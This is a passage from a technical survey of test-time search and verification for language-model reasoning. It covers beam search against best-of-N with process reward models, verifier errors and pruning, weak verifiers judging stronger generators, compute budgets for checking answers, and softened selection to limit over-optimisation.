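With four candidates, the generator almost always offers a correct next step, so the remaining failures come from the PRM's mistakes, which more candidates don't remove. Best-of-N starts below the search and overtakes it between 8 and 16 candidates. A real PRM's reliability would also vary with the problem and the number of candidates, but several experiments found that search leads early and then falls behind.

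### Beam search against best-of-N

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using a PaLM 2 model that is now long out of date. They tested budgets of up to 256 generated answers, and their version of best-of-N chose the final answer by a score-weighted vote. Beam search did much better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N.

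Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Part of the reason is that lookahead uses extra computation, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 beams with a lookahead of three steps. Snell and colleagues also suspected that a stronger search exploits more of the PRM's errors. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

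The average results combined opposite trends on easier and harder problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

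One proposed explanation is that the PRM already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further search mainly favors solutions with irrelevant features that the PRM has learned to reward. On harder problems, the generator seldom reaches a correct answer on its own, so even imperfect guidance from the PRM helps.

Choosing the search method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 generated answers instead of 64. This comparison excludes the computation used to measure difficulty, which took eight times as many samples as the largest search. Snell and colleagues also estimated difficulty from the PRM's average score, without an answer key. This worked about as well when few answers were generated but lost some of the benefit when many were.

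### Correct paths lost during the search

Selected accuracy falls both when a search discards the correct answer along the way and when it fails to choose that answer at the end. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) isolated the first failure in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* by measuring the coverage of the final solutions. They later revised the study for a journal as *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), but the results described here are from the 2025 version.

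The tests compared step-by-step search with repeated sampling of complete solutions, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The verifier was either a PRM or an outcome value model, which learns from final answers alone to predict whether an unfinished solution will end correctly. Each verifier was the same size as its generator.

Search had higher coverage than repeated sampling when there were few samples. Its lead shrank as the number of samples grew, and repeated sampling eventually did better. This held for both generators, both benchmarks and both kinds of verifier.

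Higher coverage from repeated sampling would not necessarily give a user better answers, because a person or a verifier still has to choose among the samples. Suppose repeated sampling has 90% coverage and search has 80%, but search leaves a larger share of correct solutions among the finalists. If the verifier picks a correct solution, when there is one, 70% of the time after repeated sampling and 85% of the time after search, selected accuracy is 63% for repeated sampling and 68% for search. Search's coverage can also fall behind that of repeated sampling while still rising.

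Yu and colleagues attribute the lost coverage to two verifier failures. Misranking means that the verifier scores a wrong partial solution above a correct one. Wrongful pruning means that the search discards every correct partial solution. Suppose a search has eight partial solutions, one of them correct, and keeps the top two. If the correct one ranks second, the verifier has misranked it, but the search still keeps it. If it ranks third, the search prunes it. When the search finally returns a single answer, the correct solution must rank first. Keeping more partial solutions at each step therefore protects against pruning but does not improve the final choice.

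Both failures were worse on harder problems and on problems unlike those the verifier was trained on. Even if the verifier is no less accurate on harder problems, the search is more likely to prune every correct partial solution because fewer of them are correct to begin with. If four of the eight partial solutions are correct, two wrong ones must outscore all four for this to happen, whereas if only one is correct, they need to outscore only that one.

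Snell and colleagues had found that beam search helps on moderately hard problems. This is compatible with the result above, despite the apparent conflict, because they measured the accuracy of the selected answer. On a hard problem, a search could lose the correct path more often than repeated sampling does and still return the correct answer more often, if repeated sampling produces one correct solution among dozens of wrong ones and the verifier can't identify it.

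Widening the beam can be impractical. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search discards every solution that begins with a particular first step unless the beam is wider than $2^{H/2-1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 40 steps, that is a width of about half a million. The scores in this example are exact values rather than a model's estimates, so the failure comes from using them to prune. The example was built to make beam search fail and does not indicate how often real problems have this form.

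### Wider beams with a good scorer and a bad one

A search can also score steps by the generator's own probabilities instead of using a trained verifier. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee for one such method, which returns the solution the generator is most likely to write. The guarantee does not depend on a reward model's accuracy. But a successful search can still return a wrong answer, because the most probable solution may be wrong.

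*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with a PRM, the 7-billion-parameter *Math-Shepherd* model, as scores in the same beam search. Perplexity is a probability-based score that is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The test set had 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With beam width k, the search generated k continuations of each of k beams and kept the best k of these k² candidates.

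| Generator | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | PRM, k = 1 | PRM, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The standard errors range from 1.0 to 3.7 points, so the declines with perplexity could be partly chance, but the gap between the two scorers at k = 4 is 11 points for Llama and 13 for Mistral. The PRM was trained on mathematics but helped on questions from many subjects, which is encouraging.

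To explain the results, Dalal and colleagues model one round of selection. There are $n$ candidates, of which one is correct. Its true quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and the scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every score. The highest of the $n-1$ wrong scores gets a bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ simply because it is the highest of many. Setting this bonus equal to $\Delta$ gives

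$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A modest improvement in the scorer permits a much wider search. When $\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, $\hat n$ is less than 3, so even a beam width of 2, which gives four candidates, is too wide. A ratio of 2.33 allows about 16 candidates, or a width of 4, and a ratio of 3 allows 91, or a width of 9.

Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't support their reading of $\hat n$ as the point beyond which search is expected to reduce accuracy. A random pick from the pool is correct with probability $1/n$, and a scorer with any positive $\Delta$ does better at every $n$. With equal noise on all candidates, the ROC curve is concave, so by the result of Dorner and colleagues, one round of best-of-N selection cannot get worse as the number of samples grows. Selection gets harder in the model because a larger pool still contains only one correct candidate.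 If perplexity did reduce accuracy below that of a single sample, its errors must have been systematic, with some wrong steps reliably scoring above correct ones, as fluent but empty steps could.

The formula's numerical predictions also remain untested, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$. They did not find a width at which the PRM stopped helping. They stopped at width 4, where one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single GPU.

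They suggest treating a small margin between the top two scores as a warning sign, which can be checked without an answer key. In one subject, 44% of the selections by perplexity had a margin below 0.1, and in one of those selections a wrong path beat a correct one by 0.009. A small margin is ambiguous, though, because two equally good steps should also get similar scores.

### Which PRM, and which generator

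The same *Math-Shepherd* PRM did poorly in a broader comparison by Liu, Gao and colleagues, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025). They paired generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with PRMs of 1.5 to 72 billion and tested them on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME competition, with budgets of 4 to 256. Besides best-of-N and beam search, they tested a method that divides the budget among separate subtrees and runs a beam search in each, so that wrongly discarding a partial solution in one subtree doesn't affect the others.

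With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, both kinds of search improved greatly with a larger budget when guided by PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series. When guided by *Math-Shepherd* or either of two PRMs from the RLHFlow series, search did worse than a plain majority vote, and those PRMs usually worked better in best-of-N.

Dalal and colleagues found a gain of six points with *Math-Shepherd* and the same generator, which is consistent with this because they compared the search with a single sample. On MATH-500, majority voting alone raised Llama-3.1-8B from 49.8% to 66.4%. Search with a PRM can therefore improve on a single sample and still do worse than a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

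The best method also depended on the generator's size. For generators below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. Between 7 and 32 billion, searching separate subtrees worked well on easy and medium problems, and beam search worked well on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues reason that small generators rely on a verifier to select each step, which strong generators don't need.

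The paper's title refers to Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with a budget of 512, and Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 71.4% answering once. On AIME, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%. Every PRM in the study was larger than the 1-billion-parameter generator, so a stronger verifier was guiding a weaker generator.

| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Best search setting |
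|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

In these MATH-500 results, where "search" includes best-of-N, the gain over majority voting shrinks from 27 points for the smallest generator to less than 5 for the largest. A larger verifier also helped Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter PRM and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues also report strong results from a 7-billion-parameter PRM with the 72-billion-parameter generator, for which best-of-N worked better than step-by-step search. The last column probably overstates the method's performance, because it gives the best setting for each generator, which a user would first have to find.

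Even with a well-matched PRM, step-by-step search may not be worth the compute it uses. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a PRM of the same size and series on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coverage of 8 samples | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7% |
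| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at every step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best of 20 candidates at every step | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly less accurate than best-of-8, but they generated far more text. Choosing the best of 20 candidates at every step was no better than choosing the best of 6, as one would expect if the PRM's mistakes limited accuracy. Best-first search did by far the worst. It always continues the highest-scored partial solution anywhere in the tree and stops at the first one that is finished, so it depends heavily on comparisons between partial solutions of different lengths.

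PRMs of the same size can perform differently depending on how they are trained. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports tests with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, a beam of four, and between 4 and 12 continuations per beam. The paper's own PRM, trained on both step labels and final answers, did best overall. With 12 continuations and a 4-billion-parameter PRM, it beat an outcome value model by 4.9% on both MATH-500 and a set of Chinese examination problems. A PRM trained on automatically assigned step labels did much worse than either, and its accuracy varied more as the search widened. The outcome value model remained competitive, which suggests that good step labels help in ranking unfinished solutions but are not essential.

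### How often to consult the verifier

A search does not have to score every step. In the ten-step example at the start of this section, if the PRM scores only every fifth step, it can discard the correct path only twice, but the generator has to write five correct steps in a row with no selection in between.

| Candidates | Choice after every step | Every 2 steps | Every 5 steps | At the end only |
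|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 71% | 57% | 35% |
| 8 | 60% | 77% | 83% | 57% |
| 16 | 60% | 77% | 90% | 80% |

Each row uses the same number of generated steps throughout. The best interval grows with the budget because a larger budget makes it likely that at least one candidate completes more steps without error. The example assumes that the PRM judges five new steps as reliably as one. Researchers who varied the interval on real benchmarks also found that a fixed interval limits the gains from search. By adjusting it during the search, they reached accuracies up to 3.1% above beam search and 3.6% above best-of-N, with less than half the computation.

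Longer intervals also suit models that reason at length before answering, since their text often has no clear division into steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2.5 million reasoning traces to estimate the chance of success at any point in a solution. It guided DeepSeek models one block of text at a time, and a score-weighted vote chose the final answer. This combination made better use of additional computation than standard methods such as majority voting. A small verifier can therefore guide long reasoning, at least when trained on a large amount of suitable data. The final vote may also have helped, because it doesn't rely on any single high score.

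### Finding the first wrong step

The usual way to test a PRM without running a search is to give it a finished solution and ask it to find the first wrong step. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) does this for mathematics, and PRMs still have difficulty with it.

Skill at finding errors does go with better search results. Liu and colleagues plotted search accuracy on MATH against a measure of how well each PRM judges steps, and fitted the curve

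$$Y = 7.66 \log X + 44.31,$$

where $X$ is the PRM's score and $Y$ the search accuracy. If the logarithm is the natural one, doubling the score adds about five points, and raising it from 60 to 80 adds about two. The curve rests on only a handful of PRMs, which also differed in their base models and training data.

Cinquin and colleagues measured how PRM scores correlate with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. They take the lower figure as evidence that the PRM judges early steps poorly. The drop may be partly unavoidable, because the final answer also depends on steps the generator has not yet written, which no verifier could predict perfectly. Whatever the cause, beam search discards its first candidates when the scores are least informative. The correlation was also lower on problem sets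 outside the PRM's training data, except far from the end of a solution, where it was low on all the problem sets.

Even an accurate PRM can be unreliable in a search, because its benchmark accuracy is an average over ordinary solutions. Suppose a PRM gives 5% of wrong steps a top score and judges the rest correctly. If 12 of the 16 candidates in a round of search are wrong, the chance that at least one of them gets a top score is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The search will often continue from that candidate, copying its error into several beams and building later steps on it.

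The benchmark task of finding the first error also differs from what a search requires, because a search must choose among correct steps as well, and some are more promising than others. A step that repeats an earlier true statement contains no error, so a PRM could find errors perfectly and still give that step a high score. A search guided by such a PRM could fill a solution with repeated statements and make no progress.

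This is an example of distribution shift, in which a model's inputs in use differ from those it was trained on. The shift can begin before any search if the PRM was trained on another generator's solutions. Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels for GPT-4's solutions. With PaLM 2 as the generator, even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors, so they trained a new one on PaLM 2's solutions. Yet the new PRM gave high scores to repetitive and very short solutions, so matching the training data to the generator did not remove the shift caused by search.

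That shift is visible in the length of the outputs. In experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, tree search generated much more text than best-of-8 but returned solutions with fewer steps and words. Liu and colleagues compared two RLHFlow PRMs with the same generator and budget, and found that searches with one used nearly twice as many tokens as searches with the other. The PRM that led to higher token use was trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens, against 237 for the other, which may explain the difference. In one case they examined, the PRM trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short, wrong answers, while a search with the other PRM took longer and found the correct answer.

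## Measurements of weak verifiers paired with stronger generators

In most of the benchmark tests above, the verifier was about as capable as the generator. Measuring the effect of a weaker verifier requires varying both models and comparing many pairs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce AI Research did this in *Variation in Verification*, using each of 15 language models as both generator and verifier.

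### Fifteen models judging one another

Fourteen of the fifteen models were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each wrote 64 answers to every problem in a set drawn from 12 benchmarks, which contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers then took eight answers per problem from each generator, four correct and four wrong where possible. Every verifier wrote out a check of each answer, then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

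Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution is more often wrong, so it rejects correct answers that disagree with it. Another model searched GPT-4o's checks for such mistakes and found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, so they explain a large part of the effect but not all of it.

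Comparing answers in this way can make a verifier harmful on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every correct answer but accepts half of the wrong answers if the generator's mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong options, so selection lowers accuracy. On the hardest reasoning questions, the verifiers' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

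The strength of the generator mainly affected how often verifiers caught errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it is the weaker solver. It solved about 40% of one group of hard mathematics problems, while Qwen3-32B solved about 60%.

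The ceiling formula for accept/reject sampling shows how much this matters. The table's generator accuracies and its constant true-accept rate of 95% are assumptions.

| Generator's accuracy on one sample | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy among accepted answers | Verification gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 92% | 12 points |
| 80% | 17% | 82% | 2 points |
| 50% | 68% | 75% | 25 points |

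The first two rows differ only in the rejection rate, and the lower rate removes most of the gain. The last row is closer to what one would expect from a weak generator. Its generator starts 30 points behind the one in the second row and finishes 7 points behind.

Zhou and colleagues also found that filtering answers with a verifier narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger generators. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. Over all the problems in a subject, filtering closed a smaller share of the gap for most pairs of generators, between 30% and 50%.

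The study filtered a fixed pool of 64 answers and measured the share of accepted answers that were correct, which is the expected accuracy of choosing an accepted answer at random. This estimates where the accuracy of accept/reject sampling would level off, but not how accuracy changes as N grows. Because the verdicts were only pass or fail, no answer could be chosen for an extreme score, so the study could not have detected the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found.

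### Why errors by strong generators pass

Solutions 1 and 2 to the cookie problem contain the two kinds of error Zhou and colleagues describe. A verifier can catch the slip in solution 1 by redoing the multiplication, but it has to compare solution 2 with the question to catch the misreading. In the paper's case studies, weak generators contradicted themselves or made slips like the one in solution 1, while strong generators tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

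To see whether this was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These surface errors were rarer in answers from stronger generators. The trend fits the explanation but does not prove that having fewer surface errors caused the lower rejection rates.

More lenient judging could also contribute, since Iyengar's reward models gave higher scores to a larger generator's answers, whether right or wrong. Suppose a verifier's verdict depends on a hidden score that is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If it accepts 95% of a weak generator's correct answers and rejects 68% of the wrong ones, then raising all scores until it rejects only 17% of wrong answers would increase its true-accept rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, to 99.9%. Zhou and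 colleagues found true-accept rates approaching 100% for the strongest generators, so their results do not rule out this explanation. If leniency is the main cause, a verifier that gave graded scores could recover much of the lost accuracy with a stricter threshold, but choosing that threshold would require some labelled answers.

A third possibility is that Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B may share blind spots because the same company developed both. That can't explain the whole pattern, because rejection rates fell with stronger generators for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas.

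Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two verifiers trained to reason at length, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in their thinking mode. Longer reasoning improved error detection on easier problems. These verifiers, too, rejected fewer wrong answers as the generators became stronger.

### What a stronger verifier adds

Averaged over all problems, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the share of problems a model solved. This relationship held best on problems of medium difficulty. It flattened out on hard mathematics problems, where Qwen3-32B verified answers no better than Qwen2.5-72B despite solving far more of the problems. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points. A model that can solve a problem can still accept a wrong answer when the argument for it is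 well constructed.

Replacing a weak verifier with a strong one helps only in some conditions. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and whenever the generator was strong. The weak verifier could replace the strong one in those conditions only because neither helped much, with gains of about ten points at best and often less.

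The comparison covers only weak verifiers and ones roughly equal to the strongest generator, so it leaves open what a clearly superior verifier would achieve. GPT-4o was the strong verifier only by comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model. On the hard mathematics problems mentioned above, no model in the study solved more than about 60%, roughly the rate of Qwen3-32B, so GPT-4o was at best about as good as the strongest generator there.

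### Verifiers trained on easier problems

A verifier can also be at a disadvantage because the people who trained it could label only the easier problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people give reliable labels on easy tasks and none on hard ones, whereas Burns and colleagues used unreliable labels on hard tasks.

Sun and colleagues trained generators and reward models on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark, which has five difficulty levels, and tested them on all five. The models were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model. The tests paired generators with verifiers of equal size, and also paired the 34-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. When a reward model ranked 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% accuracy on 500 test problems. A majority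 vote over 256 samples from a generator of the same size reached 43% or 46%, depending on the training data. The reward models helped most on levels 4 and 5, which they had not been trained on.

These results are encouraging for supervision because the verifiers stayed useful beyond the problems they had labels for. However, they did not have to generalise far, since level 5 problems come from the same kinds of competition and cover the same topics as level 3 problems. Zheng and colleagues later found with their benchmark that PRMs generalised poorly to problems harder than those in MATH. Sun and colleagues could also measure success on the hard problems because the answers were known. A supervisor without those answers would not know at what difficulty the verifier stopped working.

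### Self-checking and outside checkers

Self-verification, in which a model judges its own answers, shows how much a verifier can help when it is only as strong as the generator. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sample answers at random and check each one. With enough samples and checking, it did better on popular benchmarks than o1-Preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. Both models are now old, but the improvement is large for a method with no trained verifier.

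The model's checks became more accurate as the pool of answers grew. The ceiling on accept/reject sampling assumes fixed error rates, but a larger pool can change those rates if the verifier sees more than one answer at a time. Zhao and colleagues found that comparing answers helped the model locate errors, since two solutions that disagree must diverge somewhere. A larger pool may also contain clearer versions of a correct solution, and the search needs to recognise only one of them. The way an answer is written also affects how easily it can be checked, because the chains of thought that help a model find an answer are harder to verify.

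Without such help, the models Zhao and colleagues tested were very poor verifiers. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* similarly reports that language models from several families were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, across several benchmarks that included multiple-choice questions and programming. This contradicts the common assumption that checking is easier.

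A verifier can be less accurate than the generator and still help. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 70% of the time, but 90% of the answers it accepts are correct. A verifier that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time but wouldn't improve on the generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares verifiers by the gain they produce instead of by their accuracy.

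Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They predicted the gain for each generator-verifier pair from accepted answers pooled over a whole benchmark. Pooling overstates the gain a user would get, but the predictions were still useful for ranking pairs. In real searches with 144 pairs, predicted gains correlated with measured gains, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts per problem than with three.

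Verifiers produced the largest gains when they judged answers from models in other families, smaller gains with other models in their own family, and the smallest with their own answers. Across pairs of models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

A verifier that solves the problem itself and accepts only answers matching its own is less effective when its mistakes resemble the generator's. Suppose the verifier solves a problem 40% of the time and the generator solves it 80% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer 10% of the time when both are wrong, the verifier accepts 40% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones, so 96% of accepted answers are correct. If their wrong answers match half the time, the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers, and accuracy among accepted answers falls to 84%. A much weaker solver can therefore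 be a good filter for a stronger one, provided it makes different mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' Weaver also depends on its verifiers making different mistakes.

Dissimilarity between verifier and generator is probably not the only reason outside verifiers did better in the experiments. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator's answers, but most of the models in other families are weaker, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' errors are easier to catch. Lu and colleagues also found that stronger solvers made better verifiers for other families. Their results therefore support choosing a verifier from a different family, but they don't show that a weak one is enough.

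The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may explain why self-verification worked so well for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had not been trained to reason at length and so may have left more errors for a second pass to find.

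Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about facts. A model can check a Sudoku solution using only the rules, but it usually can't check a fact without already knowing it.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A verifier has an easier job when it can look facts up. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One question asks for a video game released in 1992 and gives clues, such as that the third game in the series inspired a later sequel and that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could take hundreds of searches, while checking a proposed game takes only a few searches per clue.

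Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared the effort of solving a question with that of checking an answer by counting how often models used a search tool. GLM-4.5, an open model, averaged 75 calls to solve a BrowseComp question and 18 to check an answer. The ratio was smaller on easier benchmarks. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the open model K2 needed 6.2 calls to solve a question and 5.8 to check an answer.

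Where checking answers took much less work than generating them, it was a better use of extra computation than generating more answers. With GLM-4.5, a majority vote over eight answers was right 35.7% of the time. Voting over 32 answers raised accuracy to 40.8% but took about 560 more calls. Having the same model check the original eight answers and weighting the vote by its confidence raised accuracy to 45% with about 100 more calls.

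Zeng and colleagues also paired a weaker solver with a stronger generator. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model specialised in web research, answers 43% of the BrowseComp questions correctly by itself, while GLM-4.5 answers 19%. Tongyi DeepResearch wrote 16 answers to each question, GLM-4.5 checked them, and a weighted vote chose among them. Accuracy rose to 69%. The researchers had chosen GLM-4.5 as the verifier because Tongyi DeepResearch was poor at checking answers, worse than GLM-4.5 despite solving more questions.

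The 26-point gain from having GLM-4.5 verify Tongyi DeepResearch's answers is some of the clearest evidence that a weaker solver can supervise a stronger one. Part of the gain probably comes from voting, since GLM-4.5's own accuracy nearly doubled under a plain majority vote. The test used only 100 questions, so the result has a standard error of about five points. GLM-4.5 is also a much larger model than Tongyi DeepResearch and is weaker only in that it solves fewer of these questions. Most importantly, GLM-4.5 based its verdicts on evidence from web pages that neither model wrote. A verifier has no such evidence when it judges a long proof or strategic advice.

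### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

Counting only the answers makes verification look cheaper than it is. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) included the checks in the count. They used generative verifiers of the same size as the generator and averaged several checks of each answer. If S is the number of answers, V the number of checks per answer, and λ the length of a check relative to an answer, the total cost is proportional to

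$$S\,(1 + \lambda V) .$$

In the main experiment, a check could be twice as long as an answer. Checking one answer 32 times can therefore take as much compute as writing 64 more answers. At that length, a compute budget large enough for a majority vote over 260 answers covers only four answers with 32 checks each.

The next table gives results for several generators, each checking its own answers or those of the model it was fine-tuned from. "Matching" means reaching the best accuracy of a majority vote, and the multiples are relative to the computation the vote needed.

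| Generator and benchmark | Computation to match the vote | Improvement over the vote | Computation for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

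For most budgets, writing more answers and taking a vote worked better. Verification became worthwhile once the vote had levelled off, at around 128 answers for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. It helped more on hard problems, as one would expect, since voting cannot pick out a correct answer that is rare. The AIME 2024 result also bears on the question Sun and colleagues raised, because the verifier had trained only on the easier MATH problems. The smaller improvements are uncertain. The MATH tests used 128 problems and the GPQA test 64, so several of these differences amount to a handful of problems.

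Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on checks written by GPT-4o also let it match the original model as a verifier with up to 16 times less computation. GPT-4o had seen the correct solutions when it wrote those checks, so this reduction, too, depends on problems with known answers.

For large budgets, Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws to the best split between generating answers and checking them. The best number of answers grew with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per answer grew with the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many answers and about 2.5 times as many checks per answer.

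These figures are for verifiers as large as the generator. If a verifier had a tenth of the generator's parameters and wrote checks of the same length, 32 checks would take as much compute as generating 6.4 answers instead of 64. The same compute budget would then cover 35 fully checked answers instead of four. Whether that improves the results depends on how many more wrong answers the smaller verifier accepts.

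A verifier can be much smaller if it uses work the generator has already done. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a verifier with about 2 million parameters. At the end of each reasoning step, it reads the generator's hidden states, which are the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. Earlier research had found that these states contain information about whether an answer is correct. On four mathematics benchmarks, the verifier matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and benchmark.

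Such a verifier is tiny, but it is not limited in the same way as a small model that reads text, because it uses the generator's internal states and the generator has already done most of the processing. It still needs training answers labelled correct or incorrect, and companies do not usually give outside users access to those internal states. The comparison was also with another very small verifier, so it does not show how this one would perform against a PRM with billions of parameters.

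Checking only some steps is another way to reduce computation. PRMs that write out their reasoning for every step are accurate, but the computation they need grows with both the number of solutions and the number of steps. *GICA*, by Amiri, V and colleagues, treats the choice of what to check next as a bandit problem, like finding the slot machine that pays best while playing the others as little as possible. The method uses what it learns from one step to estimate the quality of related steps, and it looks for the best few solutions without checking everything. On three mathematics benchmarks, it was as accurate as checking every step and used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing bandit methods, which also avoid exhaustive checking. Because it aims to match the accuracy of exhaustive checking, it reaches the same wrong answer if the PRM consistently approves a particular mistake.

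## Trials of methods that limit over-optimisation

When a larger search starts to select answers that the verifier overrates, a user can search less aggressively, discount the highest scores, or improve the verifier. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with best-of-N. The methods differ in how much the user must already know about which answers are right.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N samples N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the method returns that answer with probability

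$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda r_j}} .$$

At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The softened selection in the robot experiments worked the same way. On the four cookie solutions, best-of-4 always returns the misreading, while soft best-of-4 is right 50% of the time at λ = 0, 52% at λ = 1.5 and 31% at λ = 10. Softening avoids most of the damage here, but even the best setting barely beats a random pick, because the scores are a poor guide to which of these solutions are correct.

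*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best λ, or the best N for ordinary best-of-N. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores.

1. Replace each proxy score with its rank $u$ among the generator's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
2. Write the average true score of the returned answers as a function of λ or N.
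3. Find the setting at which the slope of that function is zero.

For best-of-N, the third step means solving

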